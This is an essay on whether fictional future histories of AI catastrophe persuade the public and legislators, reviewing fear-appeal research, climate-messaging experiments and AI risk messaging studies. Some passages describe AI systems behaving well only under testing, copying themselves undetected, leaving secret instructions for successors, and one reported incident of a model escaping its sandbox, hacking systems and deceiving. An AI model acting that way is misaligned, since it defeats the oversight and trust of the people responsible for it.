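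The reply is correct, and it answers the sceptic who refutes one plot and concludes that the danger is gone. But it helps the advocate less than it may seem to, because the beginner's confidence rests on a long record of games between strong and weak players, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Someone who argues that the total probability of catastrophe is high must therefore also argue for the other routes, or give a general reason why most routes end badly, and the story does neither. There are also many routes to survival, and *Survival Without Dignity* draws much of its comedy from how unlikely each one looks when described in full.

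### The case against fictional evidence

The sharpest objection to using stories in this way came from a man who later published one. Yudkowsky wrote *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* in October 2007, eighteen years before his and Soares's book with its story of Sable. He was tired of raising the subject of advanced AI and hearing about the Terminator films. According to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he had coined the phrase in a talk in 2003. One can set out his argument like this:

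1. Writers choose events for the sake of the story, and what makes a good story is often not what makes a likely future.
2. A story settles every detail one way, whereas a forecast has to spread its probability over many possibilities.
3. So the events in stories are not a sample of real events, and a hundred films about robot uprisings are no evidence that robots will rise up.
4. A reader who begins from a story and then corrects for its flaws will usually stay too close to it.
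5. The story also takes the place of possibilities that the reader might otherwise have thought of.
6. Therefore people who draw conclusions about the world from stories will tend to get the world wrong, even if they never mistake the stories for fact.

The claim about writers' motives needs adjusting for the works discussed here. Yudkowsky borrowed an observation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without a fight, because they would be no fun to watch. Growiec has written very nearly that kind of story, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues put accuracy ahead of drama. But a writer who wants to warn people also selects events because they lead to the catastrophe. For example, the story could not have served as a warning if its safety tests had caught the model.

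Experiments on explanation support the psychological claim that readers stay too close to a story reasonably well. People who explained a patient's suicide could not put their explanation aside, even though they knew the suicide was hypothetical. The claim that stories crowd out other possibilities has less direct support, and a good story might just as well start a reader thinking. The whole argument depends on the claim about sampling, which is hard to fault. An author can make any event follow any other, so a sequence of events in a story is not evidence that those events would follow each other in the world.

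People who defend fiction as an aid to thinking can accept all of this and still argue that stories expose assumptions that abstract warnings leave hidden. "We could lose control of AI" commits the speaker to very little, and a listener can agree without picturing anything. Someone who turns the warning into a story has to decide which system was involved, who was watching it, what the tests missed and why nobody switched it off. Each decision is an assumption that readers can then challenge. *Thought Experiments in Design Fiction for Visualization* (2024), a paper on imagined technologies as a research tool, similarly describes counterfactuals as a way to "uncover hidden assumptions" and test how robust a theory is.

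Growiec's first story gives critics more specific claims to dispute than the sentence "We could lose control of AI" does. One critic could deny the starting point, that a model with OnionAI's training would leave secret instructions for its successor. Another could grant that but ask how a program of that size could copy itself around the world without anyone noticing the traffic. A third could accept everything up to the release but argue that the board's decision hardly mattered, because a rival company would have released something similar within months. This last objection is the most useful to a legislator, since it implies that a law binding a single company would have changed nothing.

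Reading a story critically is the opposite of being absorbed in it. Green and Brock found that absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes, but the defence of fiction depends on readers who notice more. A writer can hope that readers will first feel the story and later take it apart, but the qualities that serve one purpose tend to hurt the other. Footnotes, probabilities and alternative endings prompt readers to step back from the story. *AI 2027* has many of these, and they make it weaker as fiction.

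A future history still has several uses if Yudkowsky's argument is right. A writer can use one to explain an idea that is hard to grasp in the abstract, such as a model that behaves well only while its makers are testing it, as long as the case that real models might do this doesn't rest on the story. Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable in roughly this way, so the later book does not contradict the earlier essay. A writer can also use a story to answer someone who says software could not conceivably kill people. The story only has to describe one coherent way this could happen, even an unlikely one, in which experts can find no step that would fail.

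A committee's staff could also use a future history to start a premortem. They would stop reading before the narrator explains the disaster, write down what they think caused it, and then compare their list with the author's. They would be imagining the causes themselves instead of reading the narrator's explanation first, and that is the part of a premortem that the evidence supports. The comparison would also show which of the author's causes none of them had thought of.

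An invented disaster is not a reason to believe the people who warned of it, although telling it as past history encourages that reading more than any other. A narrator in 2036 knows nothing about who was right that the author did not know at the time of writing.

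## What fear does in persuasion, and when it fails

Most of the AI stories end with nearly everyone dead, presumably to frighten readers. *Apocalyptic framing* presents an issue chiefly through the possible end of humanity or civilisation. A *fear appeal* tries to persuade an audience by describing a threat to them. The two often overlap, but not always. A photograph of a smoker's lungs is a fear appeal without an apocalypse, and an astronomer can explain how the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable without wanting anyone to act.

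The communication researcher Kim Witte writes in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) that a typical fear appeal first describes a threat and then recommends a response. By that standard, Clymer's story has only the first part, because it asks for nothing specific.

Writers often confuse several properties of a threat. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *likelihood* is the chance that it will happen. Psychologists usually study likelihood as *susceptibility*, the chance that it will happen to the person reading. A leaflet which reports that one woman in fourteen will develop breast cancer conveys low susceptibility, and becomes more personal if it adds that the reader runs that risk too. A story about extinction doesn't need that addition, because extinction would include the reader. *Nearness* is how soon the harm would come and how close to the reader it would be.

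*Efficacy* combines the belief that a recommended action works (response efficacy) with the belief that one can take it (self-efficacy). Someone may be sure that a worldwide halt to AI development would prevent a catastrophe, but also sure that nothing she does will bring about a halt.

Risk experts often multiply probability by severity. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to take an unlikely catastrophe seriously. But Witte notes that the public does not use this formula and gives more weight to whether a hazard seems controllable, familiar or voluntary.

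### Acting on the danger or managing the fear

Witte introduced the *extended parallel process model* in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. In the model, a person first judges whether the threat is serious and could affect her. If she thinks not, the message has no effect. If she thinks so, she becomes afraid and then judges whether any action would prevent the harm and whether she could take it. If the message doesn't address these questions, she relies on what she already believes.

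Someone who thinks a remedy is within reach turns to *danger control*, which means doing something about the threat. In Witte's example, a person learns about the risk of skin cancer and decides to wear sunscreen. A person who thinks it is already too late turns to *fear control* and deals with the fear instead of the threat. He may refuse to think about cancer, decide that the risk is exaggerated, or resent whoever brought it up. The perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines which reaction they have.

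*Appeal to fear in health care* describes three such defences that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: not paying attention, becoming hostile to the communicator, and avoiding or playing down the subject. An observer would have trouble telling whether a senator who calls an AI story's author a crank is managing his fear or has read the argument carefully and found it weak.

Witte also describes a critical point, where the threat begins to seem bigger than the remedy. People with great confidence in the remedy never reach this point, so more fear leads them to act more, while people with no confidence in it reach the point at once. For those in between, a message becomes more persuasive as the threat grows, until they suddenly give up. In the Israel Democracy Institute's story, some 200,000 people die. A writer who raised the toll to everyone on Earth, but still asked readers only to call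 their representative, might push them past the critical point.

The model is hard to test. In the model, people weigh efficacy against threat, but the two have no common unit, so a researcher cannot say in advance how much efficacy balances a given amount of threat. And because denial, anger and avoidance all count as fear control, almost any unwelcome reaction can seem to confirm the model afterwards.

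Witte's discussion of technological hazards comes closest to AI. She uses a map of risks from the psychologist Paul Slovic, with one axis from common to dreaded and the other from known to unknown. Witte suggests that people tend to perceive a high threat and low efficacy when a hazard is both dreaded and unknown, as with DNA technology, radioactive waste and nuclear reactor accidents. AI is not among her examples, but the catastrophe in Growiec's first story would fit the same category, since it is new, fatal, beyond anyone's control and invisible until it is too late.

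After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to calm people by telling them that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a French poll taken near the Chinon and Civaux power stations, in which only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty per cent wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened, and 43 per cent wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity. A legislator who reads a future history might likewise first ask what anybody plans to do about it.

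Witte lists angry protest among the ways people living next to a reactor might manage their fear, and Growiec asks his readers to join protests. For a risk such as skin cancer, protest would distract people from using sunscreen. But when only governments or companies can remove a danger, protest is one of the few things a citizen can do about it, so a march could count as either danger control or fear control.

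### Whether a threat works without a remedy

Frightening messages persuade people, on average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations more than a milder message or none. By the conversion applied earlier to stories, about 57 people in 100 would accept the frightening message, compared with 43 in 100 in the comparison group.

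The effect was larger when the message presented the threat as both severe and likely to strike the reader, when it included a statement about efficacy, when it recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly, and when more of the audience were women. The most frightening messages worked no worse than moderately frightening ones, which counts against a general rule that too much fear backfires. Eighty-nine of the samples received messages that mentioned death, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for three predictions about when mentioning it should help or hurt.

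They also tested whether a fear appeal with no efficacy statement backfires or only works less well. The data supported only the weaker claim, and the researchers concluded that nobody had identified any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They analysed only the six experiments that tested every combination of high and low threat with high and low efficacy and measured what people did afterwards. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and efficacy did so only when threat was high (by 0.71).

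Kok and colleagues returned to the subject in 2018 and argued that fear appeals are effective only in very rare cases. They dismissed the apparent success of frightening pictures on cigarette packets because the studies did not take smokers' self-efficacy into account. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their article. Dolores Albarracín, a co-author of the 2015 meta-analysis, was one of the commentators. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, the replies accused the team of taking a one-sided view of the literature.

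Both camps find that efficacy helps, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. They differ over whether a threat alone achieves anything. The larger collection is the better guide to attitudes and intentions, and it shows a modest benefit from threat alone. The six experiments are a cleaner test of behaviour, but six is a small number to base a rule on. The claim that fear never backfires also has at least one reported exception. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

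A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two kinds of efficacy across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals with a statement that the remedy worked had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those with no mention of whether it worked. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). The finding about self-efficacy is provisional, however, because only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of statement independently.

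The results may depend on what readers already know. Smokers know that quitting would help, and most people know how to get vaccinated. A message that leaves out efficacy can therefore still reach people who already know what to do and that it works. That would explain why threat alone often works in health campaigns. It would also make those campaigns a poor guide to AI, where few readers know which law would prevent a catastrophe or how it would pass.

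Writers should not rely on their own sense of what works, or treat a friend's terror at a draft of an AI story as evidence that it will persuade. *Reactions to threatening health messages* reports a study in which people predicted the results of earlier experiments with high-threat and low-threat booklets. They correctly expected the high-threat booklets to cause more anxiety. They also expected readers to rate those booklets more highly and to come away believing that they were at greater risk. In the original experiments, readers rated the high-threat booklets lower than the low-threat ones and came away believing that they were at less risk.

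### From personal health to a law

About 80 per cent of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín collected concerned health, and about half involved people aged 18 to 22. Messages about the environment and society, the nearest category to public policy, had an average effect of only 0.06, the smallest for any of the ten topics. That amounts to roughly 51 or 52 people in 100 against 48 or 49. The figure comes from eleven comparisons, so it may change, but an advocate who cites the overall average to support a campaign for a law is relying mostly on studies of cancer, smoking, vaccines and HIV.

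One reason for caution is that sunscreen protects the person who puts it on, whether or not anyone else uses it, while a voter who calls her representative about AI gets almost no protection from her own call. Witte discusses radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. Testing was cheap, and people could fix the problem fairly easily without waiting for the government, but the public hardly responded because people didn't feel threatened. A reader of the AI stories, by contrast, may feel very threatened but have nothing to fix at home.

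Members of Congress are in a better position than voters, but not by as much as the stories imply. They can easily vote for a bill, but getting it out of committee, through both houses and past the President is hard. Even then, the law has to work on companies that may move abroad or compete with foreign rivals. Response efficacy for a statute thus depends on whether it can pass and whether it would prevent the harm, and a senator might believe one but not the other. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide halt, which would plainly stop the disaster in the story but which no single legislature can order.

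Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals had larger effects on actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than on repeated ones, such as dieting. Fear appeals may suit politics better in this respect, because a vote or a co-sponsorship is closer to a one-time action. However, researchers have measured actions much less often than opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured behaviour. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

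### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is the subject most like AI catastrophe that has a large body of experiments. Both threaten everyone, the worst of both lies in the future, and individuals can do little about either without governments. Unlike AI catastrophe, climate change has a long record of measurements, and people can already see its effects in floods and heatwaves.

The best-known warning against dire messages is Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They proposed that many people believe the world is just and orderly, that news of a coming catastrophe threatens this belief, and that people protect it by doubting the news. In their first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their politics, their scepticism and how just they thought the world was, then read a news article about global warming (Association for Psychological Science,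 *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). For half of them, the article ended with apocalyptic consequences. For the others, it ended with possible solutions, such as technology that could reduce emissions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

The second experiment had 45 online participants, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. The researchers had half of them unscramble sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to strengthen their belief in a just world for a few minutes, and gave the other half sentences with the opposite meaning, to weaken it. They then measured the participants' scepticism. Feinberg and Willer report that both experiments supported their explanation.

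The samples are small, and the two endings in the first experiment differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a remedy. Witte would therefore predict the same result without any reference to justice. An advocate can't tell from this experiment whether to remove the apocalyptic content or add a solution.

In *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole studied how people respond to images of climate change. They found that frightening images attracted attention but did little to engage people personally, and that images connected with everyday concerns did better.

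A much larger experiment allows a direct comparison between a doom-laden message and an exercise in imagining the future. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One group read the doom-laden message, an illustrated text in which anyone worried about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of the possible terrors. Another group wrote a letter to a child under five, who would read it in about 2055 as an adult with a family, describing what they had done and wanted to do to protect the planet and how they hoped future generations would remember them.

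| Outcome | Gloomy message | Letter to a future generation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Not the best method; any average gain was under 2.3 per cent | Not the best method; any average gain was under 2.3 per cent |
| Support for climate policies | Smaller average effect than the letter; lower support among people with low to moderate initial belief | Up 2.6 per cent, the largest gain of the eleven |
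| Willingness to share information online | Up 12.1 per cent, the largest gain of the eleven | A smaller gain |
| Planting trees through a tedious task | Fewer trees | Fewer trees |

The most effective way to strengthen belief in climate change was to make the danger feel near. Participants read about two recent disasters in their region and wrote about how climate change would affect them and their community. A future history can imitate this by setting its catastrophe in the reader's home town, but it has to invent the disaster.

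For an advocate of new laws, the results on policy support matter most. The letter increased support among people at nearly every level of initial belief, but the gloomy message reduced it among those who began with low to moderate belief, the people a campaign most needs to win over. Witte's model does not obviously predict this drop, because people who doubt that climate change is real should perceive little threat and be unmoved by the message. Perhaps they sensed an attempt to manipulate them. Unlike Feinberg and Willer, Vlasceanu and colleagues found no average fall in belief itself after a dire message, although they compared it with a passage from Dickens, not an article about solutions.

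Sharing takes almost no effort, and gloomy messages were the most effective at prompting it, even among people who generally did not believe in climate change. An AI story may likewise spread widely online because it is frightening, and some of the people who share it may be no more willing to support a law than before.

For the task that required effort, participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page, up to eight, paid for a real tree. No method led to more trees than the control group, and two of them, gloom and the letter, led to fewer. The researchers suggest that a vivid picture of the problem may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which would be a failure of response efficacy. The methods that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may instead have had less patience left. When the researchers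 adjusted for time, five of the eleven methods increased planting, but gloom and the letter were not among them.

Another of the eleven conditions resembles a future history more closely than either of these. Participants read about the dangers and causes of warming, imagined themselves in 2030, when it would be clear whether the world had acted fast enough, and wrote to their present selves about what they should do. This raised policy support among people with modest to high initial belief. Among highly educated American conservatives it was the most effective method, with a gain of 18 per cent. But the researchers' online tool can produce results for a great many subgroups, and some will show large effects by chance, so the figure justifies another experiment but isn't reliable enough to quote in a pitch.

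In both letter conditions, participants wrote the letter themselves and had to think of actions. The letter to 2055 also let them describe themselves as people who had done their best. A story about Congress sleeping casts the legislators who read it as the people who failed. The experiment did not test the effect of that difference separately, but a campaigner with half an hour might do better to ask a legislator to write a letter to 2055 than to hand over a story.

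### Two openings for a future history

The following openings are invented for comparison. Both end in extinction in the same year, so they match in severity and nearness.

> *First opening.* By the summer of 2036 nobody was left to ask how it had happened. The system had passed every test its makers could think of. It had spent two years copying itself on to machines that no one thought to check. Then it released a virus that killed everyone in eleven days.

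> *Second opening.* By the summer of 2036 nobody was left to ask how it had happened. The system had passed every test its makers could devise, but only its makers were allowed to test it. In March 2028 a Senate committee had voted eleven to ten to strike a clause that would have sent in outside inspectors. They would have looked for copies of the system on other machines, and could easily have found the first ones.

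Suppose a senator finds both pieces equally frightening. The first gives her nothing to do, so by Witte's account she would manage her fear, perhaps by dismissing the piece as science fiction or moving on to other work. The second names a decision she could still make, where one vote would change the outcome, and implies that it would have worked. She should therefore be more likely to ask her staff whether such a clause exists. This prediction extends a model tested mostly on students and health risks, and none of the experiments described here tested it on legislators.

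The prediction also depends on the reader. A senator who thinks superintelligence is impossible would stop at the first judgement. Neither opening would persuade her, and either could make her more hostile, as happened with the climate doubters. A senator outside the committee would find less to do in the second version, while a committee member might resent the accusation more than she feared the virus.

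The second opening also works only on a reader who believes the inspectors would find the copies. Otherwise the remedy will seem useless to her, and the advocate would need real evidence that inspections of this kind catch what a company's own tests miss.

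## Experiments on how the public responds to AI risk messages

Since late 2022, academics and campaign groups have shown thousands of ordinary people headlines, videos and slogans about the dangers of AI and measured the effects. Their results can seem to conflict, mostly because the studies measured different outcomes. A voter may know that some scientists think AI could wipe out humanity (awareness) without worrying about it. If she is worried, she may still doubt that a new federal agency would help. She may also want strict rules (support for regulation) but vote on petrol prices because they matter more to her than AI does (issue importance).

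### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The charge that attention to a speculative catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, became known as the distraction hypothesis. Some critics add that the distraction benefits technology companies. If the hypothesis is right, every future history of an AI catastrophe reduces concern for the people AI is harming today.

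*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, who preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only their content would differ. Three groups each read five of these items, which were all about existential risks, all about present harms or all about benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

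The table shows the difference between people who read the existential headlines and people who read none. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 registered hypotheses. Without that correction, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
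| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After reading five headlines about AI catastrophe, people rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The exception was the May experiment, where it fell by 0.42, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

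However, participants rated each harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. The editors of *Nature* were complaining about summits, front pages and officials' time, which are all limited. The experiments show that reading about extinction does not make a person care noticeably less about deepfakes, but they can't show whether a newspaper that leads with extinction has less room for deepfakes. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. That wording fits the data better than that of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the paper, which says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

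Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe, but they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. People probably give a high rating to anything that sounds serious, rather than believing that human extinction would be no worse than misinformation. If so, these ratings are a poor measure of their priorities.

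### Surveys before and after a news item

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, began testing messages earlier and more cheaply. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Alexia Georgiadis, 2023) reports its first ten surveys, each with 50 people recruited on Prolific. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered the same questions again. On average, 40 per cent added AI to their list or moved it higher. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos did better than articles, as in the health campaigns described earlier.

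There was no control group, so nobody can say how much of the 6.8-point rise came from the article or video. People who answer a question about AI and extinction before and after watching an alarming video on the subject can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Some people will also have thought harder the second time. If another 50 people had watched a video about gardening between the two sets of questions, the change in their answers would have shown how much to subtract from the 6.8 points.

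The scoring of individuals has another flaw. Georgiadis counted a higher percentage the second time as a success, and an unchanged or lower one as no effect. Suppose 100 viewers answer a little carelessly both times, and a video changes nobody's mind. If 30 happen to give a higher figure the second time, 30 a lower one and 40 the same, the average may stay the same, but Georgiadis would still count 30 people as more aware. The change from 13.5 to 20.3 avoids this problem because it is an average, in which the falls cancel some of the rises. Georgiadis did not measure how long any change lasted.

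Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes how the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Worry, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose least after a Fox News video (0.7 points) and most after items from CNN and *The Economist* (1.5 points). An article in *Time* by Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item, while a second *Time* article raised it by about 4. This is weak evidence that the bleakest writer persuades best, because only 50 people saw each item, and on the other main measure 24 of Yudkowsky's readers moved AI up their list of threats, against 26 of *The Economist*'s. The Observatory's explanation is that people respond more to outlets they trust, which would account for the weaker results from Fox News. That is plausible, but seven items with different arguments, lengths and speakers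 can't establish it.

The follow-up also reports what people answered before they saw any material. In December 2022 about 6.9 per cent named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, rising to 12.3 per cent by April 2023. This is an increase of 78 per cent, not 178 per cent as the Observatory says. The comparison is loose because only the first figure includes Dutch participants. Four months of news about ChatGPT may have raised awareness more than any campaign, but nearly nine in ten people still did not name AI. *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that also carries out polls, puts the British figure at 9 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 per cent for pandemics.

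Asking people whether their views have changed provides even weaker evidence. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had participants spend about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Participants had not been asked for their views beforehand, so these figures partly reflect politeness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) does compare the audience's answers before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, but people who choose to attend a talk about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of the public.

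### Extinction against jobs, children and electricity bills

Several research groups have tested messages about extinction against messages on other subjects, to help campaigners choose what to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random and asked which would do most, and which least, to make that person act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs scored highest, closely followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme nearest to national security, did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential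 risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most groups of respondents, and its highest rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments. But because it ranks the six themes, one must finish last even if all of them persuade people. It also assumes people know what would move them to act, and the study of health booklets described earlier suggests they often don't. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which did the underlying opinion research, and the paper argues throughout for mobilising the public on everyday harms.

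Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to the field, the preregistered study, dated March 2026, measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, which comes partly from Social Change Lab, gives the same order for 11 arguments and adds that the emotion most closely associated with action was anger, not fear or anxiety.

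If the researchers rescaled the index so that the top argument scored 100, the extinction argument's score of 14 does not mean it was a seventh as effective as the environmental one. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but that figure covers everyone in the trial and so can't show which argument produced the signatures. The researchers controlled which argument each participant read but not who got angry, so anger and willingness to protest may be linked because people already inclined to protest anger more easily.

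Social Change Lab had sought $52,750 for research of this kind in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and named the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, so it has an interest in a finding that environmental arguments work best. But the campaigners the research was meant for might have preferred a different finding, and preregistration limits how far researchers can steer a result.

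Jobs ranked first in one study and well down the index in the other. This may be partly because Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed a different country and did not test an environmental message. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This could also help explain the difference, since people might prefer a slogan about jobs to other slogans but still not attend a meeting about the issue.

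The two studies agree on extinction, despite using different methods in different countries, and this is the most dependable finding about what moves people to act. It is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction made people think AI more dangerous, because people can accept that a danger exists and do nothing about it.

The reasons are less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues propose that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They say the accelerating progress in *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people have no intuitive grasp of such growth. They acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects. The claim about death is the least secure, since the large review of fear appeals described earlier did not support similar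 predictions.

Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 59 per cent agreed. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the reasons given by those who did not. Many said that other threats were more pressing, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 per cent expected people to keep AI under control. A fictional history can show how control might fail, but it has no obvious answer for people who worry more about other threats, such as war.

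The essay that reported the index also cites behaviour outside experiments. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair, because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition.

### What raises support for regulation

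Worry and support for a law can have different causes. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message contributed most to people seeing the risk as high. Conveying that regulation would be effective seemed even more important than inducing fear for winning support for regulation. The result fits research on response efficacy, and the study is the only one here that tests that idea on AI. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute similarly urges communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

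The most relevant evidence on describing a catastrophe as if it had already happened comes from two rounds of focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they respond to well or badly. The July script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

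Then the full extent of the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became known. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolated testing environment, hacked other organisations' systems and engaged in deception. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident, and it reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

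The August script also called AI dehumanising, where the July one had said it made people dumber, and admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it does not name its client. Even so, an account of a real event appears to have succeeded where forecasts from famous people had failed. A future history shares only the form of such an account, and the August sessions can't show whether that form would have any effect without a real event.

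Engagious also found in July that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey or that officials would be competent. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A story that increases fear would not resolve such doubts, and people who already support these policies don't need one to persuade them.

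Participants in most of these studies heard only one side, whereas a public campaign would soon face replies. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. But *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which people who read that AI was good for the environment became less supportive of regulating it. Industry advertising could presumably have a similar effect.

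### Agreement without priority

Polls find very large majorities in favour of regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 83 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats. Eighty-four per cent say Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI.

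The institute argues for stricter AI policy, and these questions make agreement easy. Respondents are asked whether they agree with a statement, a format in which people tend to say yes. The statements mention no drawbacks, and few people would oppose an off switch. When the institute asked about oversight in several ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is closer to an actual bill than a promise of safety is.

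Wording alone does not explain the majorities, though. In October 2025 a Gallup poll asked Americans whether they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 80 per cent did. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good.

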